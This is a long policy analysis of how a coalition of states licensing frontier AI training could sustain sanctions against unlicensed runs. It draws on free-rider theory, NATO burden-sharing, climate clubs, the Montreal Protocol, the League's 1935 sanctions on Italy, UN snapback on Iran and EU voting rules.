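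Shared stockpiles would reduce the harm from retaliation and higher input prices. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and in 2022 they agreed to release about 180 million barrels. Gallium would be much easier to store, since the world produces less than a thousand tonnes of it a year. If a stockpile lowered the supplier's cost in the example from 12 to 9, the supplier would accept any payment above 4, so a promise of 8 would be enough if it had more than a 50 per cent chance of being kept. The supplier would also rely less on its partners' promises because the materials would already be in storage when the crisis began. But a stockpile would not make up for lost exports, so it would help a German carmaker short of magnets far more than it would help ASML.

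Exemptions work best when they cover trade that contributes little to frontier training. Suppose that exempting older chipmaking tools halves the supplier's cost to 6 and preserves 80 per cent of the benefit of enforcement. The supplier's benefit is then 4 and the partner's is 8, so enforcement is worthwhile for both if the partner pays the supplier between 2 and 6. If the exempted tools mattered more to frontier training and the benefit fell by half, the two states' combined benefit would be 7.5 and their combined cost 8, so no payment could make enforcement worthwhile for both.

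Hungary's case suggests that a phased exemption needs a fixed end date. That date also has to suit the target as well as the supplier's industry. Six months was a reasonable time for refineries to replace Russian crude, but a developer with enough chips could start and finish a frontier run in that time. A licensing coalition would therefore have to grant most of its transition periods before anyone broke the rule.

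## Would members leave the punishing to others?

A government that could afford sanctions may still prefer that others impose them. If a few states stop a dangerous training run, every state is safer, including those that kept trading with the target. Economists call this benefit a public good because no state can be excluded from it and one state's safety doesn't reduce another's. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride on the others' enforcement.

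Suppose a coalition has ten members. Each member that enforces sanctions pays 10 and gives every member, itself included, a benefit of 3. One member's enforcement is then worth 30 to the group, but that member gets back only 3 of the 10 it paid, so it is 7 worse off whatever the others do. If all ten enforce, each has a net gain of 20. If one drops out, it gains 27 and the other nine gain 17 each. Every member has the same reason to drop out, so nobody enforces and they all gain nothing.

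A penalty above 7 on members that don't enforce makes enforcing the better choice. If the penalty is 8, a member loses 8 by doing nothing and only 7 by enforcing.

The example assumes that each member's enforcement helps by the same amount, which won't always be true. If the target can buy everything it needs from a single holdout, sanctions achieve nothing until all ten members enforce them, and then each member gets the full 30. A member that trusts the other nine will enforce, because staying out would save it 10 but lose it 30. The danger is therefore mistrust more than free-riding. For enforcing to be worthwhile, a member has to believe there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other nine will all enforce. If they decide independently, each has to be about 89 per cent likely to do so.

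### Burden-sharing in NATO

The standard theory of free-riding among allies comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966). It assumes that each ally buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally, ignoring the benefit to the others. In the paper's example, Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does, so it keeps buying after Little Atlantis would have stopped. Little Atlantis then has more protection than it would have paid for, so it buys none. The result is less extreme if free protection leaves Little Atlantis with more money to spend, some of it on defence. But the alliance still buys too little in total, and the larger member's share of the cost still exceeds its share of the benefit. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser later gave the intuition that, other things equal, a member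 twice as big benefits twice as much from each extra unit.

In the licensing example, a member that gained 12 from its own enforcement instead of 3 would enforce alone, and the other nine would leave the enforcement to it.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory that larger allies spend a larger share of their income on defence, using 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match. That was statistically significant, but not strong evidence with only 14 countries. Portugal fitted worst. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share on defence because it was fighting to keep Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

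The economist Todd Sandler and others found that a member's size became a poorer guide to its spending after 1967, when NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. One likely reason is that tanks and infantry mainly protect the country they are stationed in, while a nuclear deterrent covers every ally. NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5 per cent of its GDP on defence and Lithuania 4.0 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the United States.

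Both countries border Russian territory, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected an ally with more to fear to spend more on defence, even if it was no larger than the others. This reconciles the theory with the later figures but also makes it harder to test, since one can explain almost any country's high spending by saying that it must have valued defence highly. For a licensing coalition, those figures suggest that the members most afraid of an unlicensed run, or with the most to gain privately from stopping it, would do most of the enforcing, even if they were not the largest.

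Free-riding may also decline when the danger is grave enough. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised and gave it more and more help.

### Who punishes a member that does nothing?

Somebody has to impose the penalty of 8. Suppose one member refuses to enforce, and punishing it would cost another member 4 in lost trade. If the refuser gives in, the punisher gains 3, so it loses 1 overall and won't punish. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which arises because punishing free-riders is itself a public good. The coalition could add a rule for punishing members that fail to punish, but somebody would have to enforce that rule too.

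The problem can get smaller at each step, though. Suppose the nine other members share the job, and each can take 0.9 from the refuser by giving up 0.5 itself. If eight of them act, they impose a penalty of 7.2, which is just enough. None of the eight wants to stop, because it would keep 0.5 but lose 3. But if nobody is acting, nobody wants to start, since a penalty of 0.9 achieves nothing. Punishment is therefore possible when members give up little to impose it, but they still need some reason to expect it of each other.

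Punishing an ally is also awkward because the coalition needs that ally. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that an alliance can rarely threaten to expel a member, because losing one would strengthen the common enemy. A large ally can rarely threaten to cut its own contribution either, because it usually has the most to lose. A licensing coalition that expelled the Netherlands for lax enforcement would lose its hold over ASML's lithography machines.

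Under the MIRI draft, where sanctions are optional, the others would have no agreed grounds for punishing a member that imposed none.

### Selling to the target anyway

Some states undermine sanctions rather than merely failing to enforce them. Sanctions-busting is trade by members or outsiders that replaces what the sanctions cut off. Sanctions make this trade profitable because the target will pay more to the remaining suppliers when others leave. If a member in the example could earn 5 by taking over the enforcers' customers, the penalty needed to make it enforce would rise from 7 to 12.

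The political scientist Bryan Early studied more than sixty years of American sanctions in *Busted Sanctions* (2015). He considers outside help to the target a major cause of failed sanctions. Some governments provide it for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba, while in other countries firms trade with the target for profit. Early finds that the closest allies of the United States are often among the countries that undermine its sanctions most. Many of them are rich trading countries whose firms can easily replace the lost trade, and the United States is reluctant to punish governments it needs for other purposes. Merchants in Dubai, for example, re-exported goods to Iran for years while the United Arab Emirates hosted American forces.

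AI chips are harder to replace than most goods, but they are small and very valuable, which makes them attractive to smuggle. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The range is wide because there is no reliable count. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls.

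The known prosecutions are small by comparison. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. That December, the US Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. For some time, the United States had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

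Governments along the smuggling routes face much the same choice as the members in the example. Malaysia would have to pay to inspect warehouses and data centres and might lose investment, while most of the benefit would go to the United States. It can free-ride by not looking very hard, without openly defying anyone. The smuggling estimates can't show how much of the problem comes from unwillingness and how much from the difficulty of tracking chips.

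### Tariffs that pay the countries imposing them

The main reply to this is that a coalition can make enforcement worthwhile for each member. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes doing so for climate policy. Members agree to charge their own industries a minimum price per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted and to put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus models the world as 15 regions and looks for a club that no group of regions would want to join or leave.

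Without a tariff, no region joins. Nordhaus also starts one simulation with the countries that accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that had no such penalty, and that club falls apart completely. With tariffs, the outcome depends on how much the club asks of its members:

| Carbon price per tonne | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at tariffs of 2 per cent or more |
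| $50 | A 5 per cent tariff achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at a 10 per cent tariff |

In one case, the carbon price is $25 and every rich country except the United States has joined. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a tariff of 4 per cent, because it would avoid $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from imposing its own.

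A large importer that imposes a small tariff can push down the price foreigners get for their goods, so members profit from punishing outsiders. This goes a long way towards solving the second-order problem, because members have less reason to leave the punishing to others. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders won't retaliate, and that the treaty will change trade law to forbid retaliation. China's response to American chip controls makes this hard to assume for AI. A small club would be especially exposed, since it has less trade to threaten in return.

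The profit also comes only from taxing imports. A licensing coalition could copy Nordhaus by taxing imports of cars or clothing from the target, but a ban on chip exports would still cost the supplier money.

Later work is less encouraging about small penalties. In the model of Bourany (2024), the best climate club charges $110 a tonne and imposes a 50 per cent tariff, and Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stay out. All four are major oil producers, so the penalty fails to move the states that most want to continue the harmful activity. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, find that a narrower measure, a border tax on the carbon emitted in making imported goods, delivers at best only 3.4 per cent of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would achieve.

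MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services developed in countries outside the agreement. Like a border carbon tax, this would penalise a product without restricting the rest of the target's trade. It could hurt a company that wanted to sell its model abroad but would have little effect on a government that wanted the model for its army.

### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to have overcome free-riding, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of this success to two rules. The first required members to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing certain products that contained them. The second, a minimum-participation clause, kept the treaty from taking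 effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

The ten-member example shows why a coalition might want both rules. Suppose a licensing treaty requires its members to enforce only once four states have joined. The four gain 12 each and pay 10, so each is 2 better off. If one left, the other three would each gain 9 and pay 10, so they would stop enforcing, and the state that left would lose its 2. The four therefore stay, but the six outsiders also gain 12 each without paying anything.

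A requirement that all ten states join is hard to believe, because if one refused, the other nine could still gain 17 each by going ahead without it. The state that refused could expect them to drop the requirement, leaving it with a gain of 27. This example illustrates a general result that Nordhaus takes from Barrett and others, that treaties to provide a global public good tend to attract few members, or require little of them, unless they penalise outsiders. In the example, a penalty above 7 would persuade a fifth state to join, and then each of the others in turn. Each new member would also apply the penalty in its own market, making the total penalty larger for the states still outside.

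Barrett argues that members had good reason to carry out the Montreal restrictions. If they had kept trading with countries outside the treaty, production could have moved there and their own firms would have lost business. MIRI similarly worries that companies in non-member states could undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring. A ban on services from non-member states would protect firms inside the coalition, but it would also give those firms a motive to accuse foreign rivals of unlicensed training.

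A licensing treaty could make its entry into force depend on industrial capacity as well as the number of states that ratify. For example, it might take effect only after the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had all ratified it. No supplier would then have to give up sales while another kept selling. But any of the five could hold up the treaty, and developers could go on training in the meantime.

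The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. Estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency implied that the United States would gain from controlling ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, but a developer that gives up a frontier training run has nothing equivalent to sell.

### Chips for members only

A coalition can reward members as well as punish outsiders. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful purposes. Unlike safety from a dangerous AI system, this access can be withheld from individual members. In the example, if access were worth 8 to each member and the coalition reserved it for members that enforce, a member would gain a net 1 by enforcing even if no other member did.

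The coalition gives up little by withholding this reward as long as someone else wants the computing time, so the reward also makes the second-order problem easier. The coalition would still have to decide which members were really enforcing the sanctions, because a member could announce them, collect its computing time and then ignore smuggling.

MIRI expects small states to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. It wants the founding powers to do most of the monitoring in the early years and wealthier members to share costs later. The burdens would be unequal, as Olson and Zeckhauser predicted, but accepting this is reasonable because it keeps small states inside the agreement, where inspectors can look for hidden clusters.

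Access to chips is most useful to countries that have few of them, and these countries are also the least able to train a frontier model. The United States and China already have large clusters, so an offer of supervised computing time would do little to keep either of them in the coalition.

### Punishment inside a race

Climate and ozone models mostly treat free-riding as a way to save money. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead models a competition for a prize, in which two teams race to develop a powerful AI system over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions or skips them to work faster, for example at 1.5 times the speed. If a team that skips precautions wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy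 has done best.

If the chance of disaster is above one third, the teams do better as a group by working safely, because working 1.5 times as fast no longer makes up for the prizes they lose to disaster. But a safe team always loses to an unsafe one, so unsafe work tends to spread when the chance of disaster is below about 78 per cent. Between those two figures, each team is tempted to work unsafely even though this leaves the teams worse off as a group.

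Han and colleagues then add teams that work safely and punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. Punishment reduces unsafe work in the middle range even when the punisher loses as much speed as its rival. It works best when it stops both teams completely, because an unsafe team gets the prize only by finishing. This gives some support to sanctions that hurt everyone involved. But when the chance of disaster is below one third, effective punishment suppresses fast work that would have left the teams better off.

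The model has its own second-order problem. Once the unsafe teams have gone, safe teams that never punish do just as well as those that would, so the willingness to punish can die out and unsafe teams can then come back. In part of the middle range, the population can cycle between unsafe teams, punishers and safe teams that leave the punishing to others.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, restrict punishment to teams that pledged to work safely and then cheated. A team that never pledges can skip precautions without penalty. Even so, this arrangement often reduces unsafe work in the middle range by more than punishment alone, because teams willing to pledge take precautions only with others that have pledged and skip them when racing anyone else. For a licensing coalition, this would mean answering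 an outsider's unlicensed run with unlicensed runs of its own, which the coalition is supposed to prevent.

In both models, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk. If an unlicensed system might kill everyone, rivals can't safely stand aside while someone else takes that risk, and stopping the run becomes a public good again. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models concentrate on winner-take-all races and neglect the social context of AI development. The findings suggest how punishment might work among rivals, but a coalition can't use them to decide how large its penalties should be.

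### A member that wants to train

Most of the remedies above are designed for a member that wants to save money. Suppose one of the ten members could also carry out its own unlicensed run, worth 40 to it after allowing for the danger to itself. The penalty of 8 makes enforcing, which costs 7, better than doing nothing, but the member could train, pay the same penalty and still gain 32. It will prefer enforcing to training only if the penalty for training exceeds 47. If the coalition also offers enforcers computing time worth 8 to this member, the penalty only has to exceed 39.

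Nordhaus's club fails at a carbon price of $100 a tonne for much the same reason. The cost of complying rises with the carbon price while the tariff stays the same, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff. With AI, the temptation to defect may also grow as the coalition succeeds. If nine members stop training, the tenth could have the only new frontier model, which may be worth far more than being one of ten developers.

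Fear of being overtaken could break up the coalition even if no member wanted to train at first. MIRI acknowledges that members with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race if they weren't certain they could stop an outsider's project.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this kind of behaviour in people by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants in all three groups chose it often. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

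Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Being ahead seemed to make them more cautious and falling behind less so, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory analysis after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The participants were also individuals playing for themselves, without the cabinets and intelligence services that governments have. Still, if governments react in a similar way, one undetected or unpunished training run could lead to several more.

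Rivalry helps enforcement in one way, because a member that wants to lead in AI has its own reason to stop somebody else's run. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly noticed that military allies that distrust each other may keep larger forces and so provide more defence in total. The United States and China might watch each other's data centres closely for this reason. But the same motive would make them less eager to stop their own runs, or to punish a friendly state whose run threatened neither of them.

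A minimum participation requirement probably carries over here better than tariffs or access to chips, because no member has to stop training before its rivals do. But it mainly helps a coalition get started, since a member that keeps its chips can resume training if it loses confidence in the others.

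## What happens when the target can see that members disagree?

Governments that doubt one another can rarely hide it, because ministers brief reporters, exporters lobby in public, and the target has diplomats and spies in most capitals. Leakage of disagreement occurs when the target learns, from public or private signs, that coalition members are divided over enforcement. It lowers π, the credibility of the threat.

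In the running example, a π of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.6 × 250 = 120, which is more than the target's gain of 100, so the target does not train. Suppose the finance minister of a large member then tells a newspaper that sanctions would be madness. If π falls to 0.4, the expected loss falls to 80 and the target trains, even if the members are as willing to punish as before.

A dissenter may also shrink the penalty. If trade with the dissenter accounts for a fifth of the harm sanctions would do, and the target is sure the dissenter will stay out, L falls from 250 to 200. Even if π stays at 0.6, the expected loss is then only 96.

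### When every member has a veto

Dissent matters most under a rule of unanimity, because one refusal stops the sanctions. Suppose ten members must all agree, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten agree, π, is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, which gives an expected loss of only 70. To raise π to 0.5, each member would have to be about 93 per cent likely to agree.

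Real governments influence one another, as Aambø concedes about allies, so the tenth is more likely to agree if the other nine do. If all ten copied one leader half the time and decided independently the other half, the chance that they would all agree would be about 62 per cent, which is enough to deter this target.

The chance of unanimity can't exceed the chance that the most reluctant member agrees, however strongly the members' votes are correlated. If nine members are certain to vote for sanctions and the tenth has a 40 per cent chance of doing so, the coalition has at most a 40 per cent chance of acting. The target then needs to study, and perhaps buy off, only that tenth government.

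### What an opponent learns from a public debate

Political scientists have mostly studied visible disagreement within a single country. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) models a state whose government and opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force. A rival state hears both declarations before it acts, and voters later judge the parties by the results. The opposition therefore has good reason to speak against a threat it expects to fail, and to support one it expects to succeed so that it can share the credit. The rival can treat the opposition's support as evidence that the threat is genuine and its dissent as evidence of a bluff. In the model, adding the opposition makes war less likely on average because it helps reveal what the state wants.

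The crisis over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, fits this account. In 1898 Britain demanded that a small French expedition leave the town. Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, publicly backed the Conservative government, and France withdrew. (France also had a much weaker navy, so Rosebery's support can't explain the whole outcome.)

Ramsay argues in *Politics at the Water's Edge* that such messages are credible because democratic parties compete in public. A party speaks to voters and foreign governments at the same time, so it can't easily tailor its message to each.

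This gives a coalition some reason to let its members argue. Take the target that initially thinks only one coalition in four would enforce its pledge. Suppose a willing coalition gets through an open debate without dissent 80 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one only 20 per cent of the time. If nobody dissents, the target's estimate rises from 25 to about 57 per cent and the threat deters it. If somebody dissents, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent. A coalition that forbade its members to speak would leave the estimate at 25 per cent, which is too low to deter this target anyway.

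The advice changes if the target already believes the threat. If the target's confidence in the threat had started at 60 per cent, the coalition could have deterred it without any debate, and public dissent would have cut that confidence to about 27 per cent. A coalition with a doubtful reputation therefore has much more to gain from open debate than one the target already takes seriously.

Coalition members also differ from an opposition party. A government that objects to sanctions may only be protecting its own exports, in which case its objection is weak evidence of the other members' resolve. But that government may also control something the others need. *Opposition Politics and International Crises* (Shea, Teo and Levy 2014) drops the usual assumption that an opposition can't prevent a war or influence its outcome, and models one that controls some political resources. It applies the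 model to the Quasi-War of 1798, an undeclared conflict between the United States and France. This model seems to fit a licensing coalition better, since an objection from the Netherlands would be both a sign of disagreement and a threat to keep servicing lithography machines.

### Softening the threat to keep a partner

The coalition's leader can avoid an open quarrel by asking for less. In Wolford (2014), *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, a leader wants to convince a target that it will fight, without losing a partner that will leave if the war looks too costly. Preparing for a big war helps convince the target but risks driving the partner away.

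The result depends on the target's strength. Against a weak target, even a determined leader may soften its threat, for example by preparing to bomb rather than invade. The target then doubts the threat, which makes war more likely, as Wolford explains in his summary of the article, *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*. Against a strong target, the need to keep the partner discourages the leader from bluffing, which makes war less likely. A determined leader can also prove its resolve by going ahead without the partner.

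The leader faces a similar choice over sanctions. Suppose a partner will support a ban on chip exports, which would cost the target 150, but not the full package, which would cost 250. Even if sanctions were certain after detection, the target's expected loss from the narrow ban would be only 120, so the ban deters only if π is above 0.83. If the leader acted alone, could inflict 180 and had a 75 per cent chance of following through, the expected loss would be 108. Below that threshold, the leader can deter the target only by acting without its partner, and its own exporters would bear the cost if the threat failed.

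Governments outside the coalition can have the same effect. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* models a state that needs to show restraint to a third party and resolve to an enemy. If the third party's opposition would raise the cost of war only a little, the state is less likely to make risky bluffs because it could lose the third party's support. If that opposition would raise the cost a lot, the state may hide a real willingness to fight. A coalition seeking support from India or Brazil might describe its penalties so mildly that the target stopped worrying about them.

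Disagreement also creates problems for a target that is willing to give in. Thomas Christensen, who studied both sides of the Cold War in Asia, argues in *Worse Than a Monolith* (2011) that a poorly coordinated alliance can be harder to deal with than a united one, because its opponents can't tell what it will do or which of its members can make a deal. After China and the Soviet Union split, they competed in the 1960s to support North Vietnam, and Beijing discouraged it from negotiating, so the split did not only help the United States.

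A divided licensing coalition may be unable to assure the target that it will avoid sanctions if it complies. Suppose π is 0.6, so the expected loss from training is 120, but one hard-line faction has a 10 per cent chance of getting the full sanctions imposed even on a target that complies. Complying then carries an expected loss of 25, so training adds only 95 to the target's expected loss, and the target trains. Visible disagreement can therefore defeat a threat when the loudest members are too harsh, as well as when they are too soft.

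### The League of Nations and Italy, 1935–36

The League of Nations' attempt to stop Italy's conquest of Ethiopia shows how much a target can learn about a coalition. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises had automatically committed an act of war against all the others, which had to cut off trade and finance with it at once. But in 1921 the Assembly adopted guidelines that let each member decide for itself whether a breach had occurred and allowed the penalties to begin in stages.

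Italy knew about Britain's reluctance before it attacked Ethiopia. In June 1935 a British committee under Sir John Maffey concluded that Britain had no vital interest there that would oblige it to resist an Italian conquest, and Italian intelligence obtained a copy of its report. On 10 September the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, privately ruled out military sanctions, a naval blockade and the closure of the Suez Canal, through which Italy supplied its army. The next day Hoare publicly promised "steady and collective resistance to all acts of unprovoked aggression".

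Italian troops invaded on 3 October. Four days later the League's Council found Italy in breach, and about fifty states agreed to act, but Austria, Hungary and Albania refused. From 18 November the participating states stopped lending Italy money, buying most of its goods, and selling it arms and certain materials, including rubber, tin and nickel.

The list left out oil, coal and steel, largely because Italy could buy them from states outside the League, above all the United States. But the Italian army, navy and air force ran on imported oil. On 2 November Canada's delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding all three, and the sanctions committee accepted the idea in principle. Mussolini let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. Laval got the meeting to decide on the embargo postponed until 12 December. On 2 December the Canadian government announced that Riddell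 had spoken only for himself.

Hoare and Laval then agreed on a peace plan in Paris on 8 December. Italy would receive some of Ethiopia outright and control economic development in much of the rest, together about two-thirds of the country. Ethiopia would get a strip of land to the sea. French newspapers printed the terms the next day, three days before the meeting on oil, so everyone could see that the coalition's two leading powers wanted to reward Italy despite having agreed to punish it.

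British voters were furious. Hoare resigned on 18 December, the plan collapsed, and Anthony Eden, a stronger supporter of the League, replaced him. The leak had thus also shown Mussolini that the British public was firmer than the cabinet. The League still never imposed the oil embargo. In February 1936 a committee of experts estimated that an embargo would take at least three months to work if every League member joined and the United States kept its exports at their normal level. In March, German troops entered the Rhineland, and France became even less willing to lose Italy as a possible ally. Italy took Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, on 5 May, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

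Mussolini had ordered preparations for the conquest in December 1934, so disagreement didn't cause the invasion, but it probably helped him judge which penalties he could ignore. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. The experts' estimate makes this hard to believe, and Mussolini may have been exaggerating. But he aimed his threats at the penalty France and Britain were most anxious to avoid, and the threats delayed it until it no longer mattered.

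### Reversing the veto on Iran

One remedy is to change what happens when members can't agree. Snapback is a rule under which penalties return automatically unless members vote to stop them. The Security Council adopted the best-known version in 2015, when it endorsed a deal that lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. As Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, set out, it had three steps:

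1. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant failure by Iran to meet its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had submitted one within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned once the 30 days were over.

A single permanent member can normally veto new sanctions. Under snapback, it could instead restore the old ones by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, complained that the rule set a precedent for getting round the American veto. Sievers and Daws disagreed because all five permanent members had to accept the mechanism before it could be adopted. An AI coalition therefore has a reason to adopt such a rule early, before members know which of their friends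 it might be used against.

The first attempt to use snapback, the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran, failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but claimed in August 2020 that it could still trigger snapback because it was an original participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, and the Council took no action. Even with an automatic rule, members can disagree about who may start the process.

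Britain, France and Germany had a better claim to be participants, and they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records nine votes against and two abstentions, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. A second attempt to delay the sanctions failed later that month, and they returned on 27 September.

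Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European states had no grounds for using the mechanism, and later that the Council's involvement had ended on schedule in October 2025. In June 2026 they voted against even a meeting on the subject. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* says the United States complained that two members were blocking a report by the committee that oversees the sanctions.

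That September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council. A day later, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026), Russia and China opposed a push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee. On 17 September they vetoed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) adds that they had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and that the committee could not work because members had not agreed on a chair. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member.

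Snapback guaranteed a formal decision, but it couldn't make two great powers carry it out, and China buys most of the oil Iran exports. If half of L in the running example depends on members that treat the sanctions as void, L falls to 125. Even if the other members were certain to punish a detected run, the target's expected loss would be 100, no more than its gain. The dispute also hurts detection, because members that reject the sanctions can block the people who would report violations.

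### Getting round unanimity in the European Union

The European Union has a similar problem, even though no Security Council veto is involved. The unanimity rule that shaped the Russian oil ban also applies to renewals, and the main economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all the governments extend them. A reluctant member can therefore demand concessions at each renewal. In January 2025 Hungary held up an extension until it got a statement on the security of its energy supplies. Two months later, the EU removed several people from the sanctions list as one of the concessions for Hungary's consent. Slovakia delayed another sanctions package that summer over plans to end imports of Russian gas.

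Yet the sanctions survived every renewal, and the Union adopted nineteen packages between February 2022 and October 2025. A target that took each Hungarian objection as a sign of collapse would have been wrong every time. Members that expect concessions in return for their votes will often overstate their opposition. But the concessions weakened some of the measures, so Russia still had reason to encourage the objections.

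The treaties offer two ways to relax the unanimity rule, but neither helps much with a determined objector. A member can abstain and be exempt from applying a decision, which lets the others act but may leave a gap in the sanctions. The leaders can also move some foreign policy decisions to majority voting, but only by unanimous agreement.

EU governments have recently found another way around objecting members by choosing a different legal basis. In December 2025 they used Article 122, a provision for economic emergencies, to keep about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen without having to renew the freeze every six months. Hungary and Slovakia objected, but the measure needed only a qualified majority, which usually means 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. In January 2026 the EU used its trade and energy powers to adopt a law phasing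 out Russian gas imports, again by qualified majority, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against.

The asset freeze would now last until a majority ended it, so one government could no longer end it by refusing to renew it. Opponents can still challenge the legal basis in court, and a hostile member that loses the vote may enforce the law badly. A licensing coalition would do better to settle the voting rule in its founding treaty than to look for a loophole after someone had started training.

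### Disputes over an unlicensed run

The members of a licensing coalition could disagree about whether a training run crossed the threshold, how dangerous it is, and whether to punish it. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of the first two questions and, if they agree on both, a 60 per cent chance of agreeing to punish. The coalition then has about a 49 per cent chance of acting, just below what deterrence requires in the running example. The target can therefore avoid sanctions by prolonging any one of these disagreements, without winning it.

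The threshold leaves room for honest disagreement, even though it seems the most technical of the three. Suppose inspectors know that 1,000 H100s ran for 29 days. The chips would have performed about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP at 50 per cent of their nominal speed, which is over the MIRI draft's ceiling, but only about 7.5 × 10^23 at 30 per cent, which is under it. The draft requires approval for a run of either size, so the owner would be in breach anyway, but members could still dispute how serious the breach was. This dispute would hardly matter for a run ten times over the ceiling.

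Governments differ more widely over the danger. A target could already get some idea of which states would be hard to persuade by looking at which ones didn't sign the September 2026 Call. If a coalition had to agree that each run was dangerous before punishing it, members would have to debate how dangerous AI is every time. A licensing rule avoids some of this because training without approval is itself the offence, just as driving without a licence is illegal even if there is no accident. But the rule can't force a government to pay for sanctions over a run it considers harmless.

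Officials can disagree over punishment even within one government, as a dispute in Washington showed in November 2026. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, which the company denies. The Commerce Department can restrict such a company's access to American technology by adding it to the Entity List. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026).

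President Donald Trump confirmed the rift, saying he understood both sides and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing to avoid a "blow-up with China". Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* also cites press reports that Lutnick thought it useful to keep China dependent on American AI technology. The Commerce Department has not accepted that it deliberately delayed the listing.

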